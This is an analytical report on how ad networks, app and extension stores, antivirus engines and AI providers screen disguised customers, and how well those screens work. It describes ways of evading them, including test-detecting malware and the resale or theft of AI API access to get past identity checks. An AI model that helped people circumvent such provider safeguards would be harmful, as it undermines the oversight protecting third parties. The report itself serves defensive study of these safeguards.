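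Resellers made screening harder because they passed accounts on to smaller agencies, and Meta often didn't know who the final customer was. Meta also gave top agencies special protection. When software flagged one of their ads, Meta left it running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In a sample of 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month, more than three quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that made up $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said that the numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

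Horwitz tested the system by telling three smaller agencies, under his own name, that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules. All three agreed to set up accounts. In his ads, he asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. The ads started running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users. Three agencies are too few to estimate how often agencies would agree, and he had picked ones that seemed likely to. Meta said that it forbids its Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers, and that it was reviewing its partner program.

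Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity work, told Lazarus that a platform should measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and drop the worst partners. The platform can do this without identifying every dishonest advertiser. A provider whose models reach people through other companies could do something similar.

### What verification cost and achieved

Meta's documents also contain some of the best available evidence on advertiser verification. Taiwan made large platforms verify all advertisers, and Meta's staff studied the effect. In their tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it, mainly Taiwan and Singapore. That is a useful reduction, but most of the scam ads remained.

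Taiwan's government reports much larger effects. Its digital ministry credited a year of stricter regulation with a 96% fall in investment scam ads and a 94% fall in impersonation scam ads. But Taiwan had also built its own AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a website for reporting fraud, and set up partnerships to detect scams, so the falls can't be due to verification alone. The ministry also counted only particular kinds of scam, over a longer period.

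In another analysis, unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. This difference probably overstates how much verification changes an individual advertiser's behavior, because honest companies have less reason to avoid being verified.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. This moved much of the harm to those countries and recovered much of Meta's lost revenue. According to one analysis, dishonest advertisers would keep shifting their harm elsewhere unless Meta enforced verification globally.

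Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified. That percentage of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion is about $7.9 billion, some of which would come from scams. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, but it decided to do so only where the law required it.

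Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with more impact, which fits the 29% figure. He said 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers, compared with 55% in the documents for 2024. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's figure is a share of revenue, much of which can come from a few large companies, so most of its small, new accounts could still be unverified. In a 2022 analysis by Meta, seven in ten newly active advertisers were pushing scams, illegal goods or poor-quality products. Stone said Meta routinely disables such accounts, some within a day.

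### What makes a gatekeeper stricter

Meta's 95% threshold protects honest advertisers as well as revenue, since any network that bans advertisers on weaker evidence will ban more honest ones. Google presents its reduction in wrongful suspensions as an achievement. The revenue limit, the treatment of large accounts and the reply about the Chinese agencies are stronger evidence of a profit motive, because in those cases staff weighed enforcement directly against income. A company that earns money from the customers it screens has a reason to choose a lenient threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to protect honest customers or its own revenue.

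Penalties can make it worthwhile for a platform to stop scam ads. Taiwan threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. By contrast, staff noted in a November 2024 document that revenue from the legally riskier scam ads almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement".

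Regulators also need a measure that the company can't easily improve for show. In 2024, Japanese officials were searching the Ad Library to see how common scam ads were. Meta's staff worked out which keywords people used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent until almost none came up. Stone said this wasn't misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. The deleted ads were gone, but the searches no longer gave a fair sample of the ads that remained. Le Pochat and colleagues collected ads by page instead of by keyword, and a collection like theirs would have been harder to clean up this way.

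In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to take effective measures against scam ads, including measures to detect fake accounts that post them in large numbers. It named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejects the finding and says it removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts in the past year, totals that again count only what it caught.

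In the United States, Meta has won some early rulings. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that in June a federal judge threw out a lawsuit over fraudsters' Facebook ads. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed two proposed class actions over investment scams that had cost people nearly $30 million. The judge in those cases relied on a ruling that federal securities law bars such claims under state law, a ground unrelated to how well Meta screens advertisers.

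Other cases continue. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, doesn't give Meta sweeping immunity (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Meta argued in a September filing that its terms of service never promised to keep all misleading content away from users, which it calls impossible (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

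Like ad networks, AI providers are paid by the customers they screen, so a strict usage policy doesn't show how certain a provider has to be before it closes an account. Providers don't always give in to commercial pressure. Anthropic, for example, introduced its 30-day data retention rule even though it expected the rule to put some business at risk. But ad networks have a reason to be strict that AI providers may lack, because the people who see scam ads are the network's own users and may complain or leave. A person harmed by a disguised AI customer may never have used the provider's model, and so can't respond by leaving.

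## How well do app stores and malware scanners catch disguised software?

An app store, such as Apple's App Store or Google Play, receives a copy of each program and can test it before anyone installs it, whereas an ad network often has to judge a web page that the advertiser can change at any moment. Browser makers run similar stores for extensions, which are small programs that add features to a browser and can often read the pages a user visits. Antivirus scanners check programs from any source. A dishonest developer tries to get past these checks by disguising a harmful program as something useful, such as a calculator or a wallpaper.

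### Three ways to check a program

The easiest check compares a program with known malware. A scanner that looks only for exact copies will miss a slightly altered version, so looser comparisons measure how much two programs have in common. Even these can fail by accident. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, compared extensions in the stores for Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browsers. A common similarity measure found any resemblance in only 196 of 586 pairs of versions, though each pair probably came from a single developer. They attribute this mostly to developers compressing their code separately for each store.

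A scanner can also inspect code without running it, for instance to see what data the program collects and where it sends that data. Obfuscation makes this harder by scrambling the code so that it still works but is difficult to read. Honest companies also obfuscate code to protect trade secrets, so a scanner that flags all obfuscated code will flag some of their programs. Inspection also can't reveal instructions that a program will download later.

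The most direct check is to run the program in a test environment and watch what it does, but this shows only what it does during the test. Chaudhry and colleagues note that some malicious extensions do nothing harmful until a delay has passed or a remote signal arrives. Other programs try to detect testing. In 2012 Google announced Bouncer, a scanner that ran apps on a simulated phone. Within months, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could recognize the simulation. Fox News describes a recent group of browser extensions that switched to harmless behavior whenever a user opened the browser's inspection tools.

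No scanner can be perfect, as the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved for viruses in the 1980s, but error rates vary widely in practice.

### How much antivirus verdicts vary

Antivirus engines often disagree about a file, and an engine that flags it today may clear it tomorrow. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, studied this using VirusTotal, a service that passes each file to more than 70 engines. They picked 14,423 Windows programs first submitted on one day in August 2018, about half of which had been flagged by at least one engine. They then had every file rescanned daily for 396 days and tracked the verdicts of 65 engines.

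The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times, less than 1% of the daily verdicts. About two thirds of these changes came from an engine switching its verdict one day and switching back the next. Engine updates explained 67% of all changes. Another 15% came from engines that hadn't changed, and the researchers couldn't explain those.

Even a low rate of change matters when 65 engines judge every file every day. When one flag was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files changed label at least once during the study. When two flags were required, only 3.1% did. Very strict rules were also unstable, and 45.0% of files changed label at a threshold of 50 engines. The one-flag rule was still the most common among researchers, used in 50 of the 93 papers that explained their method.

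Because a stable label can still be wrong, Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on files whose nature they knew. They made 120 new variants of existing ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files for money), checked that each one still worked, and prepared 80 obfuscated harmless programs and 156 plain ones. Any threshold from 2 to 15 flags separated the ransomware from the plain programs well. With the obfuscated harmless programs, it was hard to get precision above 90% without missing about half of the ransomware. Some engines seemed to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware instead of analyzing the program.

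The test was small, and all the ransomware came from four originals. More than half the files in the obfuscated comparison were malicious, so precision would be much lower in a store, where malware is rarer. Adding engines may also help less than it seems to, because some groups gave nearly identical verdicts. Ten flags may therefore represent only a few independent judgments.

### How unwanted apps reach phones

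Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied apps on 12 million Android devices belonging to customers of a large security company. They classified an app as unwanted if at least four of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flagged it, which covers both malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive adware. Between June and September 2019, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app. Other reasonable thresholds gave figures from 10% to 24%. The researchers consider these estimates low because they had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the app files and counted the rest as harmless.

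They also traced where the apps had come from. These were the main sources, along with web browsers for comparison:

| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of the different app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and phone transfers | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Installation tools, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
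| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play delivered most of the unwanted apps because it delivered most apps overall. Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative stores as five times riskier, based on the last column, which counts each app file once no matter how many people installed it. By number of installs, an app from an alternative store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted. Among alternative stores, the share of unwanted files ranged from 0.7% in Amazon's to 11.7% in Huawei's.

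The researchers conclude that Google's defenses work, and the comparison supports that conclusion. But it doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers couldn't see the apps that Google had rejected. Some of the difference could also arise because dishonest developers submit a larger share of the apps in other stores than in Google's.

### What Apple and Google count

According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%. Submissions include updates, so one app can count many times. The rejections cover all types of guideline violations, including 443,000 for privacy and 371,000 for spam, copying or misleading users. Only about 22,000 submissions, or 0.24%, had hidden or undocumented features, the category closest to disguise.

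Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary software, such as puzzles or calculators, and then changed to commit financial fraud. That is more than twice the number of submissions it rejected for hidden features, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts apps and the other counts submissions. Evidently, a lot of disguised software gets through the first review. Apple doesn't estimate how many such apps it has yet to find.

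Google (2026) reports that in 2025 it kept more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps off Google Play and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It doesn't say how many apps developers submitted, so outsiders can't calculate even a rejection rate. Both totals were higher in 2024 (2.36 million apps and 158,000 accounts) and 2023 (2.28 million apps and 333,000 accounts), according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

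Google says its defenses are discouraging dishonest developers from trying. That may be right, but the totals would also fall if Google caught a smaller share of bad apps. They would fall, too, if honest developers made fewer mistakes, and Google has expanded the automatic checks that warn them about common problems before they submit an app.

### How long harmful extensions stay

Google publishes its reason for removing some Chrome extensions, which lets outsiders estimate how long harmful ones stayed in the store. For *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), Hsu, Tran and Fass collected data on 10,426 extensions that Google removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One extension, last updated in December 2013, stayed in the store until June 2022.

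Hsu and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, because an extension may already have been harmful before its last update. The average also leaves out malware that Google hadn't found by the end of the study. But an extension waiting for a remote signal might have done no harm for much of the time.

User ratings did little to distinguish malicious extensions from harmless ones. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the median score among the rest was 4.997 out of 5, almost the same as for harmless extensions. Many malicious extensions were also popular. A quarter of them had more than 5,000 users, while three quarters of the harmless extensions had 220 or fewer.

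Google (2024) reported in June that less than 1% of installs from the Chrome Web Store that year "were found to include malware". If removals were still taking about a year, Google would by then have found only some of the malware installed since January. *Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of Chrome's vetting process as unexplored.

An extension removed from one store for malware can stay available in another. Chaudhry and colleagues identified 79 extensions with Edge versions that Google had removed from Chrome's store for malware. Microsoft had removed 43 of the Edge versions. Among the rest, the researchers found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, which stayed in the Edge store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions. In December 2025 they reported seven that were still available and still malicious. Microsoft confirmed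 and removed five within a day, which suggests it could recognize those five once it had a reason to check them.

### Turning harmful after approval

"AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI" was a Chrome extension that put an AI assistant beside the page a user was reading. It worked as advertised and had more than 300,000 installs. In December 2025, OX Security reported that it was also copying users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and sending them to outside servers. Google removed it on January 14, 2026.

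Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026) reports that the extension was back within two weeks, without the code that copied conversations. The operator released several more versions over the following months. On July 31, an update added 21 lines of code that opened an advertising link whenever the extension updated itself, so that the operator could earn a commission. Netskope, which sells protection against such extensions, reported this one to Google. The extension was still in the store on August 25, with 200,000 users.

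Netskope considers the advertising fraud a minor harm, but the operator could have used the same kind of update to deliver something worse. The version before the update contained no malicious code, so even a perfect scanner would have passed it. Google also had other evidence, because it had removed the same extension for data theft six months earlier. SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* (2026) reports that the store listing falsely named the developer as "DeepSeek AI", which an identity check might have caught.

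Some operators wait much longer before turning their software malicious. The extensions that hid from inspection tools belonged to a group that Koi Security calls ShadyPanda. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five of the group's extensions, including one called Clean Master, had operated normally since 2018. A mid-2024 update then let the group run any code it chose in the browsers of 300,000 users. Five other ShadyPanda extensions, all for Edge, spied on more than 4 million people. According to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), the campaigns didn't depend on technical expertise.

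Google said in 2024 that the team that reviews new Chrome extensions also monitors published ones, using both software and people. Koi's later criticism that stores check an extension at submission and then trust it, with "no ongoing monitoring", is therefore too strong, at least for Chrome. But any monitoring by the two stores evidently didn't stop ShadyPanda from reaching millions of users.

A correct review can become outdated when software changes owners. The Hacker News (2026) describes an extension that had earned a "Featured" badge from Google before its ownership changed. The new owner sent a malicious update to everyone who had installed it.

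### What has helped

Scanning files repeatedly corrects some errors even if the scanner doesn't improve. When Zhu and colleagues discounted verdicts that lasted only a day, the share of files with changing labels under the one-flag rule fell from 41.6% to 14.3%. Later scans can also use information that nobody had when the app was approved. Google says in *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems safe in 2025* that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and continues to check apps after publication.

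Stores could catch more harmful programs by searching for copies whenever they find one. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. A search for matching code in January could have flagged the other eight for review. A match justifies a review but doesn't prove that an extension is harmful. The researchers found 5,552 extensions with no known problem that shared code with extensions known to be harmful or vulnerable. In one case, a harmless extension contained the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions to use it. The researchers recommend watching such extensions because a small update could make them dangerous.

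Chrome's rules are also meant to ensure that users run the same program that reviewers inspect. The newer format for extensions doesn't let them download outside code, so everything they run has to be in the package Google reviews. In July 2023, almost 62% of extensions still used the older format. The newer one gives Google a chance to inspect harmful updates but doesn't prevent them.

Checks on the user's device cover programs that never went through a store. They also observe software in actual use, which makes it harder for a program to hide harmful behavior only during tests. Google's Play Protect, built into Android, scans more than 350 billion apps a day, a total that must include repeat scans of the same app on different phones. In 2025 it identified 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. A related feature blocked 266 million attempts to install risky apps from sources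 such as browsers and messaging apps. Google doesn't say how many harmful apps these checks missed or how many harmless ones they blocked.

A developer's record can be more informative than any single program. In Hsu and colleagues' data, developers with at least one malicious extension had published nearly five on average, and 30 developers had more than 100 each. Google had removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions for malware, but 434 others were still in the store in May 2023. The record is only useful if the developer can't abandon it by opening a new account. Kotzias and colleagues found a company that spread its apps over many developer accounts, which can keep some apps available when a store removes others.

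Verification is supposed to make this harder by tying each account to a real person or company. Google says verification has been effective on Google Play and is extending it to developers who distribute Android apps elsewhere, but it hasn't published a measurement of the effect. Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrollments in 2025 and closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns. Some of the developers whose accounts it closed had presumably passed its enrollment checks.

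Removing a program from a store prevents new installs but may leave existing copies in place. Netskope advises companies to start cleaning their own computers when a program is removed. On Android, security software generally needs the user's permission to uninstall an app and can't uninstall some preinstalled apps. Backups can also carry an unwanted app to a new phone, which helps explain why backups and phone transfers accounted for 4.8% of unwanted installs. Removed programs can also return to the store. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that had returned to Chrome's store and that Google had at some point removed for malware, though some of those removals may have been mistakes.

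### Why approval isn't enough for AI customers

A developer who wants to make an approved program harmful has to send out an update, which the store can inspect, or prepare the change in advance, for example with code that waits for a remote signal. An AI customer only has to start making different requests. The account may also change hands through a sale or a stolen login, as the "Featured" extension did. Even an accurate check at sign-up can't detect these later changes, so the provider has to keep checking the account for as long as it is open.

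A long clean record is useful evidence about most customers, but a patient customer who plans misuse can build one on purpose. ShadyPanda's extensions behaved normally for about six years before they turned harmful. If a provider monitored established accounts less closely, those accounts would become more valuable to people who want to misuse them.

AI providers that run models on their own computers have one clear advantage over app stores, because they can check each request and cut off access immediately, without removing anything from millions of devices. The closest equivalent to a program submitted to an app store is a fine-tuned model. The provider can test it before release but, as with apps, the tests could miss harmful behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

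Rescanning is harder for AI providers than for app stores. A store can keep every program it has approved and check them all again when researchers discover a new kind of malware. An AI provider can recheck only the conversations it has stored, and OpenAI's default limit for abuse-monitoring logs is 30 days. Malicious Chrome extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. If an AI provider with a 30-day limit took that long to recognize a new kind of misuse, most of the evidence from before the past month would be gone.

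## Does checking identity keep disguised customers out?

Closing a disguised customer's account achieves little if the same person can open another one with the AI provider. Identity verification, which checks a customer against documents, a live image or company records, is meant to make that harder. It may also discourage people from misusing an account that carries their real name. In Meta's own tests, verifying advertisers cut scam ads by up to 29%, a modest reduction. AI companies introduced their checks later and have published much less about how well they work.

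### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic asks only some customers to verify their identity. According to the company's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers may see a request when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. They need a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, not a scan, screenshot or digital ID, and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes.

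OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, and a customer may have to pass one or both. For business verification, a company gives its legal name, its address and information about its activities or planned use of OpenAI, and sometimes a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare the answers with official registers. For identity verification, a person shows a government ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more.

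This limit was looser when OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025. One ID could then verify a new organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The limit probably does more than the document check to keep banned customers from returning, because they now need another person's ID to get another verified account. But customers who fail verification can keep using whatever they already had access to, so the check protects only particular models and features.

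OpenAI's strictest checks are for Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved customers get "reduced refusals", meaning the models help with security work they would otherwise refuse as too risky. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of a dual-use capability depends on the user as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them.

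Daybreak has two tiers:

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Open to | Individuals and organizations | Approved organizations only |
| Meant for | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response | Advanced, authorized security tests and vulnerability research |
| Effect of approval | Fewer refusals on some general models | Fewer refusals on more powerful general models, and access to specialized cyber models |

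Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. OpenAI says that approval isn't automatic, even for customers who buy a contract. Using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires separate approval, and the model accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a hardware security key, a small physical device for logging in.

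OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, the program's application form, that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It expects them to reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards, and it can still block requests from approved customers. Neither company says in its help pages how many disguised customers the checks have stopped, or how many passed and were discovered later.

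### What the law requires

Banks in the United States have had to identify their customers for decades. Cloud companies there don't yet have a general duty to do so, although the Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the proposal would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers and report certain transactions that could help foreigners train AI models. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the banking term for such checks.

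AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as not enacted. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a post by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, describes the final version as still pending in 2026. A bill drafted that January, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order the department to impose similar duties. The proposed rule and the bill mainly concern foreigners who rent computers to train their own models, which is a different problem from customers who buy answers from a finished model.

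On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter duty on Anthropic, ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic complied by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

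Anthropic's response suggests it had no quick and reliable way to separate Americans from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Passport checks on account holders would only partly help, because they wouldn't cover a business customer's end users.

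### What a name tells the provider

A successful identity check gives the provider someone to hold accountable. The provider can recognize the same person on a later application and can name a suspect if the police ask. A security consultant with a reputation to lose also has more reason to behave than an anonymous customer.

The provider learns much less about intent from the check. A criminal can have a passport, and a registered company can plan fraud or train a rival model on the answers it buys. Knowing who the customer is may still help with a dual-use request, since a hospital's security team is more likely than a stranger to have permission to test the hospital's computers. But the provider still hasn't confirmed that the team has permission.

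Daybreak's questions about professional use are meant to fill this gap, but the applicant supplies the answers. OpenAI can look up whether a security firm exists, but confirming that each of the firm's clients had agreed to a test would be much harder.

The provider also has to assume that the person it verified is the one using the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes linking a real person to an account from protecting that account at later logins, which is the hardware key's purpose. A key makes it harder for a thief to log in, but it can't stop the owner from letting someone else use the account. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from reselling access or sharing it with outsiders. It also warned in April that when customers reach its models through another company's platform, it may know less about the user and the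 purpose of a request.

### How access gets past the check

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but people there can buy access from resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes sellers who advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building were in this business, according to someone who works there. Even if the provider has verified the account holder, it hasn't verified the people sending the requests.

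Many buyers of resold access probably have harmless purposes. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Starting with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, of which 21 (23%) had used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in the code behind 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China.

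Academic code shows that some ordinary researchers depend on resellers, though it can't show what share of all AI use goes through them. A provider that looks inside a reseller's account may therefore find a disguised customer's requests mixed in with a lot of legitimate work, and closing the account would cut off both.

Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. So a disguised customer who pays for a powerful restricted model may receive a weaker one. This limits the harm somewhat, but the provider doesn't cause it and can't rely on it.

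Stolen access is a different problem, because the thief gets the trust the real customer has earned. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have left victims with cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that underground markets trade in the stolen credentials. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report from the login company Okta, describes an organization whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud.

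Okta also examined data that was stolen from 5,871 infected computers and appeared online in August 2026. It included thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who has one may not need the password or any second proof of identity. Hardware keys leave this gap because they secure the login, and the theft happens afterwards. The stolen data also included dozens of valid API keys.

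Thieves can use a stolen account heavily before anyone reacts. Shivam (2026), summarizing a report by the security company CrowdStrike, mentions a case with nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes. When investigators trace the misuse, the verified name on the account is the victim's.

Other evaders open accounts in bulk to collect free trials and promotional credits. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 attempted sign-ups in a month from 251 network addresses, or about 418 per address. Kirk doesn't say how many succeeded. He recommends passkeys, login credentials tied to a device, and says Okta hasn't yet seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That is encouraging, but it could also be because few of the targeted services required passkeys.

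Document checks have created a market for ways to pass them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists identity brokers who create fake credentials, and mentions the exploitation of people who provide biometric data. If a real person passes the check on someone else's behalf, the provider admits the wrong customer even though the face and the document can both be genuine. Fraud of this general kind can happen on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that Anthropic linked roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese AI companies that were copying its models.

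### What resellers charge

If identity checks made accounts scarce, resold access ought to be expensive. Instead it is often far cheaper than the official service. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 resellers, and the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the buyer paid roughly $60, or 2 cents for each dollar of credit. (Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents of usage for each dollar spent, apparently because he divided yuan by dollars without converting them and then reversed the result.)

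These prices don't prove that accounts cost almost nothing to obtain. Resellers may use free credits, stolen cards or a subscription shared among many people, so the official price is a poor guide to their costs. Some of the discount may also come from selling a cheaper model under a better one's name. Still, it's hard to see how such a large and cheap supply could exist if the checks kept most resellers out.

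Some sellers offer guarantees. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that Okta found vendors with money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support. An older advertisement, quoted in eSentire's *Hackers are celebrating holidays big this year*, offered a shared ChatGPT account from $6.99 a month, with free replacement if anything went wrong in the first month. Such guarantees reduce a ban to an inconvenience for the buyer, and the sellers presumably expect to lose some accounts and include the loss in their prices.

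Reselling is still a risky business. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese article on the trade's profits, says that margins on resold access could exceed 50%, but that the market quickly filled up and a price war drove out small sellers. It also reports that account bans are common and that police have detained some operators. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper. A provider could therefore make reselling riskier or less profitable.

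### The cost of coming back

A simple formula shows how much detection adds to the cost of re-entry. Suppose that each new account costs a banned customer an amount *c*, and that the provider has a probability *d* of catching it before it becomes useful. If every attempt has the same chance and earlier attempts don't affect later ones, the customer needs 1/(1 − *d*) attempts on average to get one useful account. The expected outlay is

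*c* / (1 − *d*).

If the provider catches half of the accounts, the customer's cost doubles. Catching 90% multiplies the cost by 10, and catching 99% multiplies it by 100. The last few percentage points therefore matter most and are probably the hardest to gain.

Whether this deters anyone depends on *c*. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives prices for one component, the text-message code that many websites send to check a new user's phone number. Vendors sell the use of a number to receive such codes. A Cambridge team tracked their prices for more than 500 platforms, in research it published as *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The table applies the formula to the average prices for the year to July 2025:

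| Country of the phone number | Price per code | Expected cost at 50% detection | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $9.86 | $49.30 | $493 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $6.48 | $32.40 | $324 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.52 | $2.60 | $26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.80 | $8 |

The prices are averages over many kinds of platform, not specific to AI accounts. A new AI account may also need a payment card and an identity document, which would add to the cost. But the table suggests that a phone check alone does little to keep disguised customers out. Even if a provider caught 99% of new accounts, the phone codes needed to get one uncaught account with a British number would cost about $10.

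Verification codes are expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card prices and rules that require photo ID, and the researchers think stricter SIM rules elsewhere could discourage manipulation. That may not help a provider that accepts numbers from many countries much, because an evader can choose the cheapest. Russia has banned third parties from registering accounts. By September 2025, vendors had stopped selling codes for accounts registered in Russia, but vendors based in Russia still sold codes for other countries.

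A customer will keep trying to get an account as long as they expect to gain more from each attempt than it costs. If a useful account is worth $100 and each attempt costs $1, the provider has to catch 99% of attempts to make trying again unprofitable. If each attempt costs $20, catching 80% is enough. The best argument for identity checks and hardware keys is that they make each account more expensive, which lets an imperfect detector deter more people, even though neither reveals anyone's purpose.

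The formula gives an average, so some customers will be unlucky. At 90% detection, someone limited to ten attempts has about a 35% chance of having all ten detected. That could stop an amateur, but a large reseller can spread the losses over many attempts.

### When the attempts aren't independent

In practice, one attempt often affects the next. A provider that has caught an account can look for others with the same card, device or face, which makes later attempts more likely to fail. OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person works this way. A second attempt also costs the customer more than the first because it needs a new identity.

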